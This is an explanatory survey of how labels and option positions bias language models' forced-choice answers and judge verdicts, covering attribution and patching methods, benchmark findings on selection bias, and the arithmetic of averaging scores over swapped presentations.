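# Correcting for position and label bias when explaining how language models choose between options

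## Forced choices, option labels and attribution scores

A forced-choice question gives a language model a short list of labelled options and requires it to answer with one label, usually a letter. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text, so the scores of "A" and "B" where the answer goes show which option the model favours and how strongly. To find out how the model weighs the options themselves, a researcher has to trace each letter back to the option it labels, but the letter and its place in the list can affect the score regardless of what the option says.

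### One question in four presentations

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, study whether a model favours near or distant payoffs. In one question, they ask what innovation should aim for and offer a short-term plan, "Products we can ship this quarter", and a long-term plan, "Technologies that matter in 20 years". They use a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question, to tell the model to respond with a label and leave out its reasoning.

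What an option says is its content. The symbol that names it in the prompt, and that the model outputs to choose it, is its label. Its place in the list is its position. Two plans allow two orders and two ways of handing out the letters, which makes four presentations of the same question:

| Presentation | First in the list | Second in the list | Letter that means "long-term" |
|---|---|---|---|
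| 1 | A: short-term plan | B: long-term plan | B |
| 2 | A: long-term plan | B: short-term plan | A |
| 3 | B: short-term plan | A: long-term plan | A |
| 4 | B: long-term plan | A: short-term plan | B |

In the usual layout, the letters run down the page in alphabetical order, so swapping the two plans only turns presentation 1 into presentation 2. The swap moves the short-term plan from first place to second and also changes its letter from A to B. A model that tends to output A whatever A names (label bias) therefore behaves the same in these two presentations as a model that tends to choose whatever comes first (position bias). A study that uses only these presentations can measure only the sum of the two biases, called selection bias. Presentations 3 and 4 allow the two biases to be measured separately, because the short-term plan differs from presentation 1 only in its letter in presentation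 3 and only in its place in presentation 4.

The number of possible presentations grows quickly with the number of options. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and assigned letters in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations. The labels can also vary. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeat their attribution experiments with seven pairs of labels, including numerals, number words and a pair of geometric symbols, so that a finding does not depend on the tokens "A" and "B".

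### From logits to log-odds

The raw score that a model computes for a token is its logit. Write $z_A$ for the logit of "A" and $z_B$ for that of "B". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. What remains is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

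$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B$$

With logits of 3 for "A" and 2 for "B", the log-odds are 1, and "A" is about 2.7 times as likely as "B". If the researcher drops all other tokens and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, "A" gets 73% and "B" gets 27%. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the log-odds or these percentages. To measure the model's preference for the long-term plan, the researcher subtracts the other letter's logit from the logit of the letter that labels that plan. This gives $z_B - z_A$ in presentations 1 and 4, and $z_A - z_B$ in presentations 2 and 3.

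Effects are easier to compare in log-odds than in probabilities. The parts of a model mostly add their contributions to the logits, so an effect of a given size on the log-odds means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

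*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) describes a typical way to read an answer from a single token, which is to take the logits of the four option letters, keep the larger of the upper-case and lower-case versions of each, and apply softmax to those four values alone. As *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, this rescaling discards the probability that a model assigns to white space, punctuation or the opening word of a line of reasoning. A reported 90% for "A" may therefore be 90% of a very small part of the model's total probability. Many commercial interfaces also return probabilities only for the most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which reads answers to value surveys in this way, uses the top 20. When a letter is missing from them, the procedure assigns it a share of the leftover probability, capped at the smallest value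 observed for any other letter. This is reasonable for probabilities but riskier for log-odds, because the missing letter's true probability could be far lower and the logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities.

The first token is also not always the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two such cases. The model may open with a phrase such as "I believe" and give the letter later, or it may begin with "A" as an article rather than as an option label. One way around both problems is to let the model write its response, find the letter in it, and record the probability at that position, as *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) does.

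### Tests and judges

Multiple-choice tests are the most familiar use of the forced-choice format. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) use 12 such tests, whose questions have two, four or ten options. They take the letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, and ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears once in every position. An ordinary test run uses one order, and its score measures knowledge only if the model's choice depends on the content of the options.

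*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) describes answering by letter as two tasks: the model has to solve the problem and output the symbol that stands for the solution. The paper calls the link between symbol and option "symbol binding". One of its test questions states that an object is white, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours. This question requires almost no problem-solving, so a wrong letter would suggest trouble with the format.

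Pairwise judging uses the same format. A researcher gives a model a user's request and two candidate responses, and asks which response is better. Each option is now a whole response, perhaps several hundred words long, but the model still answers "A" or "B". As with the question about innovation, there is often no answer key. On a test with an answer key, a strong lean towards "A" causes errors on questions whose correct answer is "B", which reveals the bias. When a judge picks the first response, or a model picks the short-term plan, a single presentation does not indicate whether the content determined the choice.

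### Methods for looking inside the model

Most current language models are stacks of layers. At each token of the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Two kinds of component add to it: attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLPs, which transform the numbers at one token. The numbers a component produces on a given prompt are its activations. An attribution score measures how much a component or part of the input contributed to some output quantity, which the researcher has to choose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide an output among input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that the result also depends on a reference input, against which the method measures contributions.

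Gradient attribution is the method that takes the least compute. The gradient measures how fast the chosen output changes when one input or activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the actual value and a reference value gives an estimate of the contribution. In attribution patching, which *Conversations* (2025) uses, this is the difference between a component's activations on two prompts, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient at one point can miss how the output changes between the reference value and the actual value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit for raising the output to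 1.

Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For an output $F$, the score of input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, so over a distance of 2 the input gets the full credit of 1. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They report that 20 to 300 evaluations along the line are usually enough. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which applies the same idea to internal components. They move the prompt's input vectors step by step from one prompt to another, average the gradient of a label's logit with respect to each component's activation,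 and multiply by the change in that activation. The scores explain the difference in that logit between the two prompts. Completeness does not hold for a list of components from successive layers, because a later component may only pass on what an earlier one wrote.

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment instead of estimating it. It needs a matched pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones, and measures the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether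 it is necessary for that answer, and the two tests can disagree. A common score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted log-odds that the patch closes. If the log-odds are +2 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and +1 after the patch, the recovery is three quarters. Patching explains only the difference between the two prompts, so it can't show how the model handles what they share, such as the need to name a city.

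A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies the activation vector $r$ by a weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability, $\sigma(w^{\top}r + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Rios-Sialer and colleagues train one probe per layer to tell short-term from long-term plans. A probe explains a category that the researcher chooses, and its accuracy shows how well that category can be read from the activations. The category need not involve the model's own answer, and a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

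Steering vectors are used to change a model's activations rather than read them. In contrastive activation addition, the researcher averages the activations for many long-term plans, subtracts the average for the short-term plans, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. To measure the resulting shift in behaviour, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare the average log-probability of the words in a long-term answer with that of the words in a short-term answer, so the score does not use option letters. The difference of averages, like a probe's weight vector, is a candidate for a concept direction, meaning a direction in activation space that stands for a concept such as "long-term".

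### A letter in place of a preference

Gradient attribution and patching need an output to explain, which in a forced choice is naturally either the logit of one letter or the difference between two. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference most, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, because it is unaffected by components that raise every option equally. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the difference for patching but the logit of a single label for gradient attribution, arguing that a difference cannot show whether a component promotes one plan or suppresses the other. Both arguments are sound, but neither measure can show that the model prefers an option's content rather than its letter.

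Suppose that three attention heads each add 1 to the logit of some letter. The first head adds it to the letter that names the short-term plan, the second always to "A", and the third to the letter of whichever plan comes first. The letter that each head raises depends on the presentation:

| Presentation | Head that follows the short-term plan | Head that follows the letter A | Head that follows first place |
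|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | B |

In presentation 1, all three heads raise the logit of "A" by the same amount. They get the same attribution score when measured against a neutral reference on which they contribute nothing, although only the first has anything to do with time. Using log-odds does not distinguish them either, because each head also raises $z_A - z_B$ by 1.

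The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads can get a score. Rios-Sialer and colleagues corrupt a prompt by swapping the labels and leaving the text in order, which pairs presentation 1 with presentation 3. The second head adds 1 to the logit of "A" in both, so its contribution cancels out. The other two heads both stop raising "A" in presentation 3, so this pair can't distinguish them. Pairing presentation 1 with presentation 2 would single out the first head, at least among these three. But a fourth head, which raises the letter of the short-term plan only when that plan comes first, would get the same score from that pair. Its effect is an interaction between content and position, so it cannot be split into a separate part for each.

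## How much labels and positions sway a model's choice

Researchers can measure selection bias by moving every correct answer on a multiple-choice test to the same slot and checking whether a model's score changes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* using MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question. The model llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was option A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was option D.

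The answer position that gives the highest score differs from model to model. gpt-3.5-turbo scored highest when the correct answers were at C (74.2%, up from 67.2%) and lowest when they were at D (60.9%), while falcon-inst-40B gained 17.6 points at D and lost 13.3 at A. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the bias was widespread. Models of different sizes from the same family showed no consistent pattern, even when they shared their training data, so that data having too many correct answers under one letter can't be the whole explanation.

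The same paper measures the bias as the standard deviation of recall across the answer letters. A letter's recall is the share of questions with that letter as the correct answer that the model gets right. If the correct answers are placed randomly, the standard deviation should be near zero for an unbiased model. For llama-30B's four scores with moved answers, it is about 10 points. Counting how often the model chooses each letter is less reliable, because even an unbiased model should choose C more often on a test where C is correct more often. But the standard deviation of recall requires an answer key, and it averages over questions, so biases in opposite directions on different questions can cancel out.

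Simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce this spread. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points by default, 6.1 after a warning that the options were in random order, and 4.5 when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

### Letters or places

In the usual layout, an answer that moves to A also moves to first position. Zheng and colleagues ran two more experiments to separate the effects of letter and position. First they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared in every position, so a preference for one position no longer raised one letter's recall above another's. The spread for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. Then they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and the spread fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias was a primary cause of selection bias. They called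 the remaining position bias irregular, since it was marginal in llama-13B but pronounced in llama-30B and falcon-40B. In two of the llama-2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the spread on two of the three tests, which suggests that the two biases had partly cancelled each other.

Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of the letters. Shuffling them removes the effect of position from the measurement but doesn't show how large that effect was. A model could strongly favour the first position and still have the same recall for every letter, which the researcher would only detect by sorting the same answers by position. Shuffling also lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%, so the model may process a list with out-of-order letters differently. Removing the letters changes the task, because the model has to answer with an option's text instead of a symbol. For the open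 models, the experimenters compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. A smaller spread could come from the missing letters or from the new way of answering.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the answer-moving experiment on 11 models and found similar swings. Llama2-7b's score rose from 41.8% to 66.4% with the correct answers at A and fell to 23.4% with them at D. But the researchers disagreed about the shuffling test, which they called inconclusive about position bias. In their version, each option kept its letter and moved to a random place. They found the test inconclusive because the spread of recalls rose in some models and fell in others, by very different amounts.

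Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. Every model still favoured some symbols, and both kinds of shuffling changed the bias unpredictably. They acknowledge that they could not determine how much each bias contributes. Their shuffling experiments also covered only three subjects, because they had to check by hand for options such as "all of the above", which stop making sense when moved. Across all of MMLU, the new symbols lowered every model's accuracy and increased most models' selection bias. Varying the labels, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues do, therefore doesn't remove the bias.

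A more direct design is to change one factor at a time and compare the answers question by question. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did this with six models and six tests. In the question about innovation, their letter condition would compare presentation 1 with presentation 3, where the plans stay in place and exchange letters. Their order condition would compare presentation 1 with presentation 4, where the plans change places and keep their letters. The third condition is the usual swap, from presentation 1 to presentation 2. For each condition they report a fluctuation rate, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer changes. Their results on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, show what the separation adds:

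| Model | Letters exchanged, texts in place | Order reversed, texts keep their letters | Usual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

In the usual swap, almost every answer from the three LLaMA 2 models changes, but the other two columns show that the models fail for different reasons. LLaMA2-7B nearly always chooses the same position, so its choice of text stays the same when the letters are exchanged and changes when the order changes. The two larger models mostly choose the same letter. All three score between 44% and 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the content had very little influence on their answers.

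Across six tests, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to option order than to letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and test. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed 19.0% of its answers when the letters changed and 32.1% when the order changed. The LLaMA 2 models showed no consistent pattern. The GPT-3.5 result seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who attributed the bias to the letters, although the two teams used different versions of the model. Much of the disagreement may come from the use of two metrics, the fluctuation rate and the spread of recalls. If a model favours the first place on half the questions and the last place on the other half, the recalls can stay balanced while many individual answers change, so order has a large effect on the fluctuation rate and almost none on the spread.

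Wei and colleagues' design also has limits. In both single-factor conditions, four-option lists are lettered from D to A, an order the model may rarely have seen. Reversing a list of five leaves the middle option in place. The fluctuation rate doesn't show which position or letter the model prefers, and it includes answers that would have changed anyway if the same prompt were run again.

### Measuring bias in pairwise judges

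Researchers usually test pairwise judges by swapping the two responses and call any inconsistency position bias, but the swap measures selection bias, which combines the effects of label and position. Zheng and colleagues made this point about an earlier finding that GPT-4 favours the response from "Assistant 1", which could be a preference for the name or for the first position.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 judgements from 15 models on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and DevBench. They report three measures. Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt that give the most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistency, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to +1 for one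 that always picks the second. The published formula is long, but it reduces to a subtraction:

$$\text{preference fairness} = \frac{r - p}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $r$ is the number on which the judge is inconsistent in favour of the second response, and $p$ is the number on which it is inconsistent in favour of the first. If a judge is inconsistent on 20 of 100 pairs, 15 times in favour of the second response and 5 times in favour of the first, its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is 0.10. If the 20 pairs split evenly, its preference fairness is 0, but its position consistency is still 0.80.

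The most capable judges gave the same verdict in over 95% of repeated runs, so random variation explains only a small part of their inconsistency. On MT-Bench, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4 both had a position consistency of 0.82, and Claude-3-Haiku had 0.57. On DevBench, Claude-3-Haiku fell to 0.23 with a preference fairness of 0.75, so nearly all of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the second response. The direction of a judge's preference could change between benchmarks. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench (0.01) but clearly favoured the second response on DevBench (0.22), while GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, which favours the first. Response length and prompt length had little effect on consistency.

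### Results from 2025 and 2026

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 1,120 pairs of answers to three smaller judges in both orders. The two verdicts differed for 76.2% of the pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. This inconsistency rate is the opposite of position consistency, and it counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a mismatch. Both order effects and random variation contribute to it, but random variation alone can produce an average rate of at most two thirds, which happens when a judge ignores order and picks "first is better", "second is better" or "tie" with equal probability. Llama3-8B-Instruct exceeded that limit, so order must have affected its verdicts. The other two rates are below the limit, so they don't show by themselves whether order had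 an effect.

The paper also tested 13 models on two larger sets. In the easy set, the answers to a question came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six. The rates for three of the judges were:

| Judge | Inconsistent, easy pairs | Inconsistent, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |

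Human judges had rates of 14.5% and 33.2% on a sample of the same questions, but these figures include ordinary disagreement because different people saw the two orders.

Other recent studies measure only the average preference for one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far the first response's win rate, counted over both orders, is from one half. For 21 judges, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and reasoning and frontier models generally did better than small ones. Of the three reasoning models predicted to stay below 0.05, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038); GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. Despite its low figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap on a quarter of the pairs in Feng and colleagues' hard set. The two studies used different questions, but their figures are compatible because flips in opposite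 directions cancel out in an average.

The newest results disagree about how much position bias remains. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five 2026 language models as judges, found no position bias by its criterion in any of them, and concludes that the bias "has almost disappeared" from such judges. It did find the bias in eight typed decision models, which it studies as a cheaper alternative. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong bias in Claude-Haiku-4.5 on comparisons from the summarisation benchmark SummEval. In the 908 comparisons that the study classes as biased, the model chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons, and chose the summary shown second both times in 68 of them and the one shown first both times in 38.

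A large model can also show the bias on a harder task. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Models often changed their choice when the order was swapped, usually favoring the same position. Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. The result changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25% to 30% for small models. The small models' answers went from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, which the paper attributes to random variation and not position bias. This is weak evidence, because a random shuffle moves correct answers into a favoured position about as often as out of it, so a biased model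 would also gain and lose about equally. The models also spread their choices about evenly over the five letters, which is better evidence but rules out only an average preference. The small changes for frontier models are more convincing, at least for questions that these models nearly always answer correctly.

### Close and uncertain choices

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, conjectured that order matters only on some questions because it changes the answer when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and a position bias decides between them. To measure how far order could matter, they used the answer key to find the most and least favourable orders. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, and its best and worst scores were 13.1 points apart.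 For InstructGPT, an older model, the gap on the same test was 74.1 points. These gaps are worst cases, much larger than the effect of an ordinary shuffle.

Several of their checks support the part about uncertainty. The gap was larger on tests where the models made more errors. Reordering the options also changed InstructGPT's answer on more than 60% of the questions where it changed GPT-4's. Many of these questions had two options with similar meanings. One asked how items in shops are often priced even during a sale, with "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. When the researchers asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models replied "yes" for over 94% of the questions where order changed their answers. That figure means little without the rate for questions whose answers stayed the same.

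A more direct test, which moved only the two leading options, showed that their positions accounted for most of the effect of order. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its favourite when it came first and the runner-up came last, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so when the runner-up came first and the favourite last. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using GPT-4's best placement of the two and then the opposite placement reproduced 62.9% of the full gap between its best and worst orders. When the researchers kept the two options next to each other in fixed places and reordered the rest, only 22.7% of the gap remained.

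Later results fit the conjecture. Shi and colleagues found that judges became less consistent as the two responses became closer in quality, and Feng and colleagues found that the best judges' inconsistency rates roughly tripled from the easy set to the hard set. Wei and colleagues found higher fluctuation rates on harder tests for all but the smaller LLaMA 2 models. A flip on a close pair may also mean that the model has hardly any preference.

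This pattern alone doesn't imply an interaction between content and position. Suppose first place always adds 1 to an option's log-odds against the other option. If the model prefers one response by 3 on content, its log-odds are 4 when that response comes first and 2 when it comes second, so it wins both times. If the preference is only 0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, and the winner changes. A constant position effect therefore changes the winner only when the choice is close.

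The position a model favours can change from pair to pair, which a constant bias towards one position cannot explain. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, found this after asking three unnamed models about each pair up to 12 times in each order. On one dataset, a model was consistent on 37.1% of the pairs, favoured the first response on 30.3% and favoured the second on 32.6%. Its average preference for a position was close to zero, although order affected most of the verdicts. On nearly every pair, at least one of the two orders gave the same verdict every time. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that this happens when the preferred response is also in the favoured position, and that verdicts vary when content and position favour different responses.

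*Tampered ML* hints at another kind of interaction. When a model picked the original in only one of the two orders, a second model checked whether the first model's explanation in that order identified the planted flaw. Opus 4.6's explanation did so in 92.0% of these cases, so its successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Explanations are imperfect evidence of what determined a choice, but the order may have affected whether the model noticed the flaw at all, and therefore how it assessed the content before choosing a letter. Such an effect would not be a fixed amount added to one position's score.

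## Averaging a model's scores over swapped presentations

Swap averaging means presenting a question in several ways, matching the scores by option content, and averaging each option's scores. A bias that raises an option's score in some presentations and lowers it equally in others cancels out in the average. The researcher's choice of presentations determines which biases cancel, and for two options a short formula covers every case.

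### What each swap cancels

Call the short-term plan option 1 and the long-term plan option 2. Let $y$ be the log-odds of option 1 over option 2. In each of the four presentations,

$$y = d + kP + lT + klN$$

Here $d$ is the preference for option 1 based on content, $P$ is the effect of position, $T$ is the effect of the label, and $N$ is the interaction of position and label. $k$ is +1 if option 1 comes first and −1 if it comes second. $l$ is +1 if option 1 is labeled A and −1 if it is labeled B.

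Suppose that $d$ = 0.8, $P$ = 1.0 and $T$ = 0.5, so the model leans towards option 1, the first position and the letter A. These values are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Presentation | $k$ | $l$ | Log-odds | With $N$ = 0 | With $N$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A short-term, B long-term | +1 | +1 | $d+P+T+N$ | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2: A long-term, B short-term | −1 | −1 | $d-P-T+N$ | −0.7 | −0.5 |
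| 3: B short-term, A long-term | +1 | −1 | $d+P-T-N$ | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4: B long-term, A short-term | −1 | +1 | $d-P+T-N$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Wei and colleagues compared presentation 1 with each of the other three to see how often answers changed. Averaging the same pairs gives:

| Swap | Presentations | What remains | With $N$ = 0 | With $N$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the contents under a fixed A-then-B list | 1 and 2 | $d+N$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |
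| Exchange the letters, leave the texts in place | 1 and 3 | $d+P$ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reorder the texts, each keeping its letter | 1 and 4 | $d+T$ | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All of these | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $d$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without an interaction, averaging the two log-odds from the usual swap gives the content preference, because the position and label effects change sign together and cancel. Half the difference between the log-odds is the selection bias $P + T$, which is 1.5 here. The average still contains the whole position effect if only the letters are exchanged, and the whole label effect if the options are reordered but keep their letters. A researcher who randomises only position or only labels can therefore still mistake a bias for a preference.

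With $N$ = 0.2, the usual swap gives 1.0 instead of 0.8. The term $klN$ has the same sign in both presentations, so it favours option 1 itself and the swap doesn't cancel it. The swap would cancel an extra pull towards an option that is both first and labelled A, because that pull would favour option 1 in presentation 1 and option 2 in presentation 2. The formula would include half of that pull in $P$ and half in $T$. The model in the example prefers option 1 by 1.0 when the letters run in alphabetical order and by 0.6 when they don't. This could happen if out-of-order letters made the model's answer depend less on content, which would fit the drop in accuracy that Zheng and colleagues saw when they shuffled the letters.

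Both 0.8 and 1.0 are valid answers. The usual swap measures the preference in ordinary lists, while the average of all four presentations gives equal weight to layouts that the model may rarely have seen. A researcher can calculate the interaction from all four log-odds by adding the values for presentations 1 and 2, subtracting the values for 3 and 4, and dividing the result by four.

The formula has four unknowns and fits any four log-odds exactly, so using it requires no assumptions about the model. Setting $N$ to zero is an assumption. It holds under the separable model, in which an option's logit is the sum of a content term, a position term and a label term.

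### Log-odds, probabilities and verdicts

A researcher can average the log-odds, the probabilities or the final verdicts, and the results differ. For presentations 1 and 2 with no interaction:

| What the researcher combines | Presentation 1 | Presentation 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of option 1 | 2.3 | −0.7 | 0.8, a probability of 0.690 |
| Probability of option 1 | 0.909 | 0.332 | 0.620, log-odds of 0.49 |
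| Verdict | option 1 | option 2 | tie |

The average log-odds equal $d$ because the bias adds 1.5 in one presentation and subtracts 1.5 in the other. These shifts have unequal effects on the probability, which can't rise above 1. The upward shift raises the probability from 0.690 by 0.219, and the downward shift lowers it by 0.358, so the average falls below 0.690.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, work out how much of the preference survives. Their paper is mainly about probes and steering vectors, but an appendix covers the averaging. Writing $B$ for the combined bias $P + T$, the average probability of option 1 under the separable model is

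$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+B) + \sigma(d-B)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The expression rises with $d$ and equals one half when $d$ is zero, so the option that the model prefers on content always gets the higher average. It generally differs from $\sigma(d)$, so the strength of the preference is wrong.

That error matters when a researcher compares questions. With $d$ = 0.8 and a bias of 4, the average probability is 0.516. A question with a weaker preference of 0.3 and no bias gets 0.574, so its preference looks stronger. Averaging probabilities preserves the order of the two options within a question, but it can change how questions rank by preference strength.

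Zheng and colleagues report that averaging probabilities made the distribution over the options much flatter. They suggest that each order acts like a separate expert, so the average is more moderate than any one of them. A simpler explanation, from the formula, is that a large bias pulls the average towards one half even when the content preference never changes.

When the separable model fails, averaging probabilities instead of log-odds limits how much a single presentation can affect the result. Suppose the log-odds of option 1 over option 2 in the four presentations are 1, 1, 1 and −9. Their average is −1.5, which favours option 2 because of one presentation. The average probability of option 1 is 0.548, which still favours option 1, because the probability in the fourth presentation cannot fall below zero. Probabilities are also easier to estimate from a model that returns only text.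 Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt from gpt-3.5-turbo. If a letter never appears in such a sample, its estimated probability is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Combining verdicts discards the most information, because every content preference smaller than the bias becomes a tie, whether it is 0.01 or 1.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the effect of this loss in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of responses in both orders and either pick the better one or declare a tie. One method was to take the most likely verdict in each order and combine the two. The other was to average the two orders' probability distributions and take the most likely verdict from the average. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie half a point.

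Averaging the scores before choosing a response raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is known, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The two methods agree when the model picks the same response in both orders, so the gain came from pairs where its choice changed with the order. On those pairs, the model was often more confident when it picked the better response.

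Picking a winner on such uncertain pairs raised the squared error of the judge's stated preference from 0.240 to 0.265 on RewardBench, because a wrong winner is further from the truth than a tie. Wang and colleagues achieved both good accuracy and lower error by keeping the preference as a graded number instead of a verdict. The graded preference was 73.2% accurate whether they averaged before or after computing it, and its squared error was between 0.207 and 0.222.

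Many judging pipelines still combine verdicts, partly because this needs only the model's text output. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) uses a language model to compare pairs of student essays in both orders. If both verdicts pick the same essay, that essay gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each essay gets 0.5, even when only one verdict is a tie. A small network then turns these results into a score for every essay.

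The correction helped most where order had the largest effect, but the gains were small. Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs of essays by learners of English when the order was swapped, and the correction raised its agreement with human graders from 0.510 to 0.536, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For GPT-4o, which changed 17.0% of its verdicts, agreement fell from 0.648 to 0.645. One likely reason for the small gains is that Shibata and Miyamura draw 5,000 ordered pairs at random. Even without the second query, each essay comes first about as often as second, so much of the bias averages out over its comparisons, but it would not in a study of a single question.

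### Three or more options

With $n$ options, the safest choice is to average over all $n!$ orders, which takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Zheng and colleagues did this on their four-option tests but found that it took too much computation for five. Their alternative needs only $n$ runs because it uses just the rotations (cyclic shifts) of the list, which for four options are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Each option appears in each position exactly once, and if the labels stay in alphabetical order, it also gets each letter once.

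A set of orderings is balanced if each option takes each position equally often. The cyclic shifts are the best-known small example. If the letters don't follow the positions, the researcher has to balance them too.

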